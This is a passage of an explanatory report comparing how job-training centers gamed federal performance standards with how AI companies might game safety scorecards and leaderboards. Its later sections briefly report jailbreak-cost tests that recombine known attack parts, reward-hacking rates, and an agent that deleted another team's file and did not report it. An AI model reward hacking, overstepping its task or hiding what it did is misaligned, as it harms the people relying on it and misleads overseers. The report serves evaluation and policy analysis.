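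Congress later made this a national aim, telling the department to make sure centers increased "services and positive outcomes for hard-to-serve individuals". To qualify for an award, a center then needed at least 65 percent of its clients to be hard to serve, meaning they had a barrier to work besides poverty, such as a disability, a criminal record or no high-school diploma.

Consider a center with 100 places and many applicants of types A, D and F, where only D and F count as hard to serve. With no rule, it would enroll 100 As, and 82 percent would have jobs, but the program's average impact would be 2 points. Under the 65 percent rule, it would get its highest employment rate by enrolling 65 Ds and 35 As. That rate would be 74 percent, and the average impact would rise to 13.7 points. Taking Fs instead of Ds would raise the impact to about 17 points, but only 58 percent of clients would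 have jobs, so the center would miss a 60 percent employment standard.

In the example, the quota mostly works as intended but still leaves out the people with the worst prospects. It also gives a center no reason to go beyond 65 percent. The study of enrollment incentives makes it plausible that real centers responded this way, but it did not test the 65 percent rule.

After WIA dropped JTPA's requirements to concentrate on low-income adults, low-income and disadvantaged people made up a declining share of the adults in training, according to CLASP, an anti-poverty research organization. WIA had also opened the program to more people, so the decline doesn't show how much centers were skimming.

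### Negotiated targets

WIA also dropped the adjustment formula. Instead, the department negotiated a target with each state on each measure, and each state negotiated with its local boards. The law still required officials to consider the economy and clients' characteristics. A group of practitioners advising the department had recommended keeping a formula.

Barnow and Smith asked people involved why the department dropped the formula. Officials wanted to show that WIA was different from JTPA, and they considered the formula backward-looking and negotiation forward-looking. States had also complained about the burden of collecting data. But states told Barnow and Smith that the negotiations were largely one-sided and that the department in effect set the numbers. Local boards had similar complaints. Eberts writes in *Recent Advances in Performance Measurement of Federal Workforce Development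 Programs* that states and boards increasingly found that negotiations ignored relevant factors.

Without the formula, centers had more reason to turn away clients who were harder to help. But the 2002 reports of selective registration don't prove that removing the formula was the cause, because the measures, the registration rules and much else changed at the same time.

WIA's demand for "continuous improvement" created another problem. If a target rises whenever a center does well, the center has a reason not to do too well. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose next year's target is always one point above this year's result, and a center that can place 75 percent of its clients every year starts with a target of 70. If it reports 75, it faces a target of 76 the next year and fails. If it reports 70 and adds a point each year, it passes for six years. Heckman and colleagues think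 WIA's system probably encouraged centers to show low results early, but they infer this from the rules and don't document centers doing it. A fixed rule for changing targets, announced in advance and kept to, would remove much of the temptation.

Negotiation and statistics can be combined. By 2009 Washington State was starting its talks with local boards from a statistical model, and the department had begun to publish guidance on how much a change in a factor such as unemployment should alter a target.

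### WIOA's statistical model

WIOA made a statistical model compulsory again. Before the program year, the department uses the model's predictions when it negotiates targets with each state. After the year ends, it reruns the model with the clients the state actually served and the economic conditions it faced, and adjusts the targets accordingly. Governors and local boards must also use the model when they agree on local targets.

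Suppose a state agrees to a target of 70 percent of participants employed. Unemployment then rises and the state serves more people who left school early, so the model lowers the target to 66 percent. If 65 percent find work, the state's score is 98 percent of the adjusted target, instead of 93 percent of the original. Under the regulations, a state fails if any single score is below 50 percent, or if its average score is below 90 percent, either across a program's measures or across programs on one measure.

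The second adjustment matters most for gaming because a state that turns away difficult clients during the year ends up with a higher target, and so gains less from turning them away. This restores the protection that WIA had removed. The JTPA evidence on enrollment incentives gives some reason to expect staff to respond, but it also suggests that they will still choose among people the model treats as alike.

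The model also measures impact no better than JTPA's formula, because it predicts results from those of earlier participants. A fairer target can make skimming less rewarding without identifying the centers that help people most, as with the adjusted Job Corps ratings.

### New tests for short courses

In July 2026 the federal government extended Pell Grants, its main grants for low-income students, to job-training courses of at least 8 but less than 15 weeks. To qualify for these Workforce Pell grants, a course must pass three tests that Congress set in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025:

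- At least 70 percent of students complete the course within 150 percent of the normal time.
- At least 70 percent have a job 180 days after completing it.
- Tuition and fees are no higher than the course's "value-added earnings". These are the median earnings of aided students who completed it three years earlier, adjusted for local prices, minus 150 percent of the poverty line for a single person.

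Each of the first two tests makes the other somewhat harder to game. A school judged only on placement could push its weakest students to drop out before they counted. The completion test discourages this because each dropout lowers the school's completion rate. But if 70 of 100 students finish and 49 of those find jobs, the course still passes both tests even though fewer than half of the students who started found work.

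None of the three tests adjusts for how hard a course's students are to place in jobs, so a school can improve its results on all of them by admitting people who already have good prospects. JTPA's formula was meant to weaken that incentive. The earnings test does not correct for it, despite its name. If 150 percent of the poverty line is $24,000 and the median graduate earns $36,000, the school may charge up to the $12,000 difference. A graduate who earns $36,000 counts the same whether they earned $36,000 or $12,000 before the course.

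## How are AI lab safety scorecards made, and what does a good grade bring?

Unlike the job-training standards, AI safety scorecards come from nonprofits, independent researchers and at least one startup, and companies don't lose public funding when they score badly. Some publishers ask experts to judge what a company does and discloses. Others run the same tests on several companies' models.

### From evidence to grade

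The AI Safety Index relies on expert judgment. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, is the latest listed on the Future of Life Institute's website. Earlier editions came out in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025.

The institute's staff chose the nine companies by looking at which had the most capable models on Arena, a public leaderboard, in April 2026 and which were still investing in new models. They also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but they kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

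The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They used companies' own documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which they emailed to the companies on April 20. On June 3 they stopped collecting evidence and sent everything to the seven reviewers, most of them professors of AI or governance.

The indicators fall into six domains. Each of the seven reviewers gave every company letter grades, but only in the domains that matched their expertise. The grading sheets set absolute standards for each grade, but reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. It keeps individual reviewers' grades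 confidential.

OpenAI's grade for Risk Assessment, which covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, shows some of what reviewers weighed. OpenAI got a C+, the same letter as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though the institute ranks it first in the domain. Two reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks. It was also the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its staff's own use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Reviewers also complained that no company had run trials to see whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm.

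The Future of Life Institute published these grades:

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
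| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute's written summary doesn't quite match its table. According to the summary, no company scored above C− in Existential Safety, which suggests that at least one reached C−, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The summary also gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+, while the table gives it a C. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth on the institute's scale, so the C fits better.

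### What a grade point is worth

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so raising one by a full grade point, say from C to B, adds about 0.17. The gain is the same for Information Sharing as for Existential Safety. Information Sharing includes signing voluntary commitments and publishing the standing instructions given to a chatbot. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and progress there may take years.

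The domains have different numbers of indicators, so individual indicators can also carry different weight. The last column assumes that reviewers treat all indicators in a domain equally, though they don't have to.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Share of overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Paying outsiders to find flaws | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on a safety benchmark | 1.9% |
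| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Who is responsible for managing risks | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Technical safety research | 4.2% |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | How open the whistleblowing policy is | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Answering the institute's survey | 1.7% |

Three of the four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing. With equal weights, these three make up 12.5 percent of the overall score, three times the share for a company's technical safety research.

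Small differences in score can also change a company's letter grade. Judging by the table, a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−, and xAI, which got a failing grade, was 0.05 short of a D−. If four reviewers graded OpenAI in a domain and one of them had given it a B− (2.7) instead of a C (2.0), its domain score would have been 0.175 higher and its overall score 0.03 higher, enough for a C+.

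A better score on a single indicator might have raised xAI's overall grade. With equal weights, moving one Information Sharing indicator from F to A adds 0.4 to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score. One of those indicators is whether the company answered the survey, which xAI hadn't done.

As under WIA, averaging lets a strong result make up for a weak one. The top three companies each got their best grade in Information Sharing and their worst in Existential Safety.

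The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious safety incidents and on military use of AI. A reviewer also joined the panel. Either change could move a company's grade even if its conduct stayed the same, so comparing grades across editions takes some care.

### What the reviewers couldn't check

Unlike the federal auditors who could visit a training center and ask to see its files, the Future of Life Institute has no power to inspect AI companies' records. It acknowledges that it can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

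Companies also control most of what outsiders know about them. When reviewers find little evidence of a practice, they often can't tell whether the company neglects it or just doesn't publish about it. Reviewers disagreed over this when they assessed whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found hardly anything to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation either.

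The institute leaves out some important practices because companies rarely disclose them, such as how much they spend to protect their models from theft. It also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, and that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm AI is already doing.

The institute isn't neutral. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views may affect how harshly the panel grades every company. They matter less for the ranking, unless reviewers also favor companies whose leaders talk about extreme risks, which earns credit on one indicator.

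Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. It argues that these customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding for everyone what is safe. The objection has some force for the indicator that covers whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, since developers have little control over a model once people have downloaded it. But Mistral also has no published safety framework, and it could write one while still releasing open weights.

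### Grading documents, conduct or models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will identify and control severe risks. It last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the Index's Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. If the two scorecards agree about a company's framework, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

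Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch covers companies' conduct as well as their documents, including the safety research they publish. It was last updated in September 2025, so it is no longer a guide to current practice. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for the Existential Safety domain, adding newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman didn't cover.

Other groups test the models directly, so they don't have to rely on a company's account of how its model behaves. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, did this for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Its researchers split known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, into their basic parts. They built software that recombines the parts into new attacks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models.

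FAR.AI's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. An attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested cost $58 to develop. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's software. An expert could probably find many more ways to get past the safeguards.

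In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a broader set of tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and it promises to publish every result. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent.

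*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such run, in which an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times, so its estimates are quite uncertain. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

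A company can do well on one safety test and badly on another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reward-hacking rate, at 62.8 percent, but Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Results also vary widely between models from the same company, as they do for Gemini models on reward hacking, so none of these rankings alone measures a company's overall safety.

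Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs the board's safety and security committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. He therefore has a role both at the company that published the reward-hacking ranking and at the company that came first in it. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and anyone can examine Gray Swan's data for free. But because the test questions are private, outsiders would have trouble repeating the test exactly.

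### Who might care about a grade

Publicity is the easiest consequence to see. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of earlier editions in *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and many other outlets. Much of this attention may be unwelcome, even to the companies with the best grades. Axios led its story on the 2026 edition with the companies' weakened safety commitments and reported that the top company had received only a C+.

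Model tests can produce more flattering coverage than scorecards do. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wrote in TechRadar that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat. A company could use coverage like that in its marketing, which it could hardly do with a C grade.

The customers a good grade attracts may matter more than the headlines. Gray Swan wants its tracker to help businesses judge the risks of using a particular model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, adds that Kolter hopes for a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety as well as capability. Such competition could reduce reward hacking, since an agent that deletes another team's files causes trouble for the business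 that bought it. The incentive is weaker for safeguards against biological weapons, because most customers will never ask for help with such weapons and the harm from a bad safeguard would fall mainly on other people.

Governments could supply the missing incentive. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimal standard, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. FAR.AI proposes that governments require the AI systems they buy to meet this standard. Companies that failed would then lose government contracts, and the test would become a performance standard much like those in job training.

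A good grade might also help a company recruit researchers who care about safety, reassure investors who worry about lawsuits, or persuade lawmakers to trust it with lighter rules. These are guesses, not measured effects. One could test the effect on recruitment by checking whether job applications or departures change after a new edition of the scorecard comes out.

### Do companies respond?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them took part in the latest survey, whereas there was little or no interest at first. But Axios reported no example of a changed practice. Because answering the survey counts toward the grade, higher participation could mean that companies care about safety, or only that they care about the score.

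Even a real change in practice can be hard to attribute to a grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so Meta might have done the same work without being graded.

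There is also some evidence that the pressure is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all loosened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development in dangerous circumstances, even though the institute had been grading them. They might have gone further without the Index, but its grades were not enough to prevent these changes.

Courty and Marschke thought that job-training scores had influence partly because superiors and the public had little else to judge a center by. Outsiders also have few simple ways to compare AI companies on safety, but investors and customers can look at revenue, prices and what a model can do. A company that leads on those can probably do well despite a poor safety grade.

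If a better grade brings only modest rewards, companies are most likely to pursue one when it requires little sacrifice. On its website, the institute suggests how each company could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort", but some suggestions demand far more than others. Z.ai could write and publish a whistleblowing policy in a few weeks, while Anthropic would have to restore its commitment to pause, which could mean stopping work on a model while its competitors continued.

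## How could AI companies select or present what gets graded?

A company that wants a better grade can change how it works or change what the graders see. A selection effect is a change in a score caused by what someone puts forward for measurement, as when a training center chose its clients. A presentation effect is a change in a score caused by how or when someone reports unchanged conduct, as when a center chose the day to release a client.

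Researchers could study gaming at training centers because the centers kept dated records on every client. The evidence on AI companies comes mostly from the companies' own publications. It sometimes shows that a score changed for reasons other than safety, but it seldom shows why the company acted as it did. In other cases nobody has documented gaming, and we know only that the rules make it possible.

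### Which model gets graded

An AI company can let outsiders judge only some of the models it uses, just as a training center could enroll only some of the people it helped. The company's staff may work with a new model well before the public can, and outside researchers can't test it until they have access. The model can still do harm in that time, for instance if someone steals it.

The AI Safety Index covers this gap only partly. Three of the 35 survey questions concern internal use, and one indicator covers how a company monitors the models its staff use. But the benchmark results come from flagship models, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that companies still do too little to examine the risks of internal use. Nobody has shown that a company kept a model internal to protect its grade, and companies have other reasons to delay a release, such as unfinished safety work.

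Some scorecards let companies choose which model is graded. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring rating of how much AI developers disclose, each participating company is asked to designate its flagship model, taking into account spending, capability and effect on society. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored the French company Mistral on Mistral 7B, which anyone can download. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored it on Mistral Medium 3, whose weights are not public. Mistral lost the point for open weights, and its total fell from 55 to 18, partly because it earned no points for disclosing the data and computing power used to build the newer model.

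### The best of 27 versions

The clearest evidence of selection concerns AI models' capability rather than their safety. Arena, the leaderboard that the institute used to choose which companies to grade, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates competitors' strength from the results of their contests. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52 percent of their contests, and a 100-point lead raises that to about 64 percent.

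*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena, which did not publish the scores of versions the companies rejected. It counted 27 such versions from Meta between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and none from university labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

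A company can gain from this even if all its versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Suppose N versions share the true score S, and σ is the standard error, the typical amount by which luck shifts a measured score. On average, the best measured score will be

S + c × σ

where c grows with N. If the errors follow a bell curve, c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, a company that picks the best of 27 identical versions can expect a score 20 points too high.

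Singh and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the error ranges for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, and the ranges for the two different versions also overlap. But a company that enters many versions and keeps the best takes advantage of this noise, so the reply doesn't answer the criticism.

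The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from twenty. Arena objects that they drew the scores from a bell curve and chose its width, which determines the result. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same objection. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is what the formula gives for a standard error of about 5. The advantage fades as new votes come in, because those votes played no part in choosing the version.

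Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. If ten versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score is probably better than average. Arena thinks it is good that companies can find their best model this way. That is reasonable as long as the answers Arena's visitors prefer are also the most useful elsewhere.

Arena and the researchers also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew they could test many versions. Arena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any company may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, and that large companies enter more models because they develop more. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, and they disclose this. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025.

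Another case involving Llama 4 looks more like deliberate gaming. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Arena said Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized to appeal to human judges, and should have made this clearer. The downloadable version was different, and Arena then added it to the leaderboard. Meta had tuned its entry to what the leaderboard measures, but this doesn't prove that it meant to mislead anyone. Arena attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy.

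The motive for private testing is harder to judge, because a developer often finishes with several good candidates and needs some way to choose. Arena defended the practice by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so nobody can advertise a higher score from testing. Willison objected that a company can release whichever version scored highest. Training centers had a similar advantage when they chose a client's termination date.

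A company could run a safety benchmark on many versions of a model, or several times on one version, and publish the best result, though nobody has documented this practice on a safety scorecard. The part of the score due to luck would last, because new votes don't correct a published benchmark result as they can a score on a vote-based leaderboard.

### Which tests and which testers

AI companies publish far more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, 12 published tests of their flagship model's capabilities. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model, and only three reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone sue the company.

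The experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index found gaps of this kind too. Meta left out tests of whether its models can manipulate people, and xAI had no data on whether its models can do AI research. One reviewer criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and companies' failure to explain how they choose which risks to test. The grades in the same domain also drew a complaint about "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when they are only marginally safer on the largest risks.

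This resembles a training center that tries harder to phone clients who have jobs. With AI companies, we have evidence of a gap but no proof of its cause, because outsiders can't distinguish a test that a company ran and kept quiet from one it never ran. A company may also have a good reason to withhold results, for example if they would help someone build a weapon.

AI companies also choose who tests a model before release, and they can decide what the testers may look at and whether they may publish. Similarly, centers under JTPA collected their own follow-up results, so the organization with the most to gain from a good score also controlled the evidence for it. Reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their external testers, and that other companies disclose little about testers' freedom to publish. Almost no company had an independent expert review its safety tests.

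A paid tester isn't necessarily lenient. Testing is expensive, and an unpaid tester who hopes to be invited back may feel just as much pressure. For the 2026 edition, the institute began asking companies about each tester's financial ties, role in the company's governance, if any, and dependence on the company's business. Nobody has shown that a company turned away a strict tester to protect its grade, so this too is only a possible form of gaming.

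### Which companies answer

Five of the nine companies graded in 2026 answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, which was the first time xAI had not answered since the Index's first edition. Five of the eight companies graded in the previous edition had participated, which Cumming (2025) welcomed as a "win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

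The companies that answered the survey had an average score of 1.83, against 0.58 for those that didn't. Credit for answering explains little of this gap, because it can add only about 0.07 to the overall score. The answers could help more by supplying evidence for other indicators. For example, companies that haven't published their whistleblowing policies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, can describe them in the survey. Companies with good practices also have more to gain from answering.

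The Transparency Index gives a better idea of how much answering matters. In 2025 its researchers asked companies to report on all 100 of its indicators. Seven did, and the researchers wrote reports for six others from public sources. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six.

Wan and colleagues checked whether the companies that wrote reports were simply more open than the others. They looked at six indicators that depend on public material, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights, which the researchers could find without a company's help. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The report writers were therefore somewhat more open to begin with, but this gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores. Writing the report probably accounts for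 much of the remaining difference, though six indicators and 13 companies are a small sample.

Sixteen of the 23 companies contacted that year sent no report. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency doesn't suit a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. Ten of the 16, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score, so not reporting kept them out of the ranking. Similarly, a job-training center's employment rate could leave out clients the center failed to reach by telephone.

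Companies gain less by not responding to the AI Safety Index, since the institute grades them whether or not they reply. Silence can still hide bad news that only the company could report. It clearly leaves reviewers with less information, but the motive is harder to determine, because a company may have little to show, too few staff to answer or no respect for the scorecard.

### A transparency rating across three editions

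The Transparency Index also comes closest to a before-and-after study of how presentation affects scores. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses how much it pays the people who prepare its training data. Over three editions, they changed first who supplied the evidence and then what counted toward the score.

| Edition | Who supplied the evidence | Indicators | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
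|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers, from public sources | Original 100 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | Companies, which could add unpublished information | Same 100 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Seven companies; researchers for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The average rose by 21 points in seven months, with the same indicators and standard for awarding a point. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures, the average would have been about 44. The other 7 points could come from information that the researchers missed in 2023, disclosures made between the editions, or changes in which companies took part. Among the eight developers scored both times, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

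Companies could earn some points without changing how they built their models. The average score on indicators about data workers rose from 17 to 50 percent, largely because more developers stated that they used no outside workers to prepare data. A company that had never used such workers could gain points by saying so. Training centers could similarly raise a score by changing the date on a form.

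But the comparison with training centers has a limit, because a client gained nothing when her center changed her termination date, whereas a reader learns something when a company reveals how much computing power it used. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states the aim of encouraging companies to share more. A company that publishes a figure to earn a point has done what the researchers hoped, whatever its motive. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its first model card (a document describing a model) for Jurassic-2 while the researchers were preparing the 2024 edition.

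A public rating can also improve products. Bommasani and colleagues cite an audit that found face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. A year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while two companies left out of the first audit still had large gaps. The second audit checked the same problem as the first, so it doesn't show whether the companies also fixed problems that nobody was measuring.

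In 2025 the researchers tightened the scoring criteria because some earlier disclosures had earned points without being useful. Companies had previously received credit for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now had to list the capabilities they had specifically trained the model to have. The average score fell to 41, and seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower than before.

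The fall doesn't prove that the 2024 gains were superficial. Fewer companies wrote their own reports, and most of the indicators were new or altered. Some companies also disclosed less, so points earned for one model may not carry over to the next. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, had published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

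Google explained some of what it withheld, arguing that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Anthropic repeated one sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. These explanations may be sincere, but they also show that a company can say more about why it withholds information without disclosing any more of it.

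### Writing to the indicators

IBM raised its score from 64 to 95 between 2024 and 2025, the highest score in the Transparency Index's history. The researchers had begun giving companies an example of a satisfactory answer for every indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. IBM plainly wrote its answers to satisfy the indicators, but it also provided real information, including that its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build. Only one other company disclosed a cost.

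Companies could also improve their reports after seeing a first set of scores. In 2025 they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Many of these changes may have corrected the researchers' mistakes or supplied facts that had been hard to find. Even so, a company with time to argue about its score can do better than an equally open company without that time. Presentation affected the scores, but the evidence gives no reason to think that IBM or AI21 Labs misled anyone.

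The large companies may be aiming lower. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished around the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. If so, their incentives resemble those of a training center in Georgia, which earned nothing extra for beating its standard. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures, and the five similar scores could have many other explanations.

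Companies can game a safety scorecard in this way more easily than a transparency rating, because a document is only indirect evidence of safety. A company that copies another's risk framework, changes the name and publishes it becomes a little more transparent, but its models become safer only if it follows the framework.

Companies might also time what they publish around the grading cut-off. A company that expected the June 3 cut-off for the 2026 Index could publish a new policy in May and hold back an embarrassing test result until July. Training centers did something similar at the end of the program year. Nobody has checked whether AI companies publish more good news just before the cut-off, so there is an opportunity for gaming but no evidence of it. Several companies updated their safety frameworks before the 2026 edition, but legal deadlines explain those updates at least as well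 as gaming does.

### Training for a known test

A company that knows a benchmark's questions can train its model on them or on very similar ones. To measure how much this can help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. They then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from Arena, with an AI model as the judge.

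The model won 23.5 percent of its comparisons with no Arena data in its training data, and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of it. This shows that training on data similar to a test can more than double the score while bringing only limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge isn't the same as its own leaderboard, so the result doesn't show how far a company could rise there.

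The researchers did the training themselves, so the experiment isn't evidence that any company trains for safety benchmarks. But much of the Index's Current Harms domain relies on public benchmarks that companies can study in advance. In 2025, none of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests, and outsiders can rarely check.

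Such training can still be worthwhile. If a company teaches its model to refuse all requests for instructions for making poisons, a higher score on a benchmark of such requests reflects a safer model. But if the model learns to refuse only the benchmark's wording, someone can get the instructions by rephrasing the request. Similarly, a training center's calls before the 13-week follow-up could lead to lasting work or only to a job on the day that counted.

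### Pledges that companies later weakened

A promise is often the easiest thing for a company to offer a grader. Several indicators in the AI Safety Index give credit for signing voluntary commitments, such as those made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In the Safety Frameworks domain, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai also got some credit for commitments they had signed, though they had published no framework of their own. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

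The most important pledges were the promises to pause if a model came close to certain danger thresholds. By the institute's account, four companies had retreated from them by July 2026:

- Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.
- OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it can adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behavior.
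- Google DeepMind in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments, though the institute gives no details of the change.

Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected that developers had allowed themselves to apply their rules less strictly if competitors weren't strict either. They feared this would encourage a race to the bottom.

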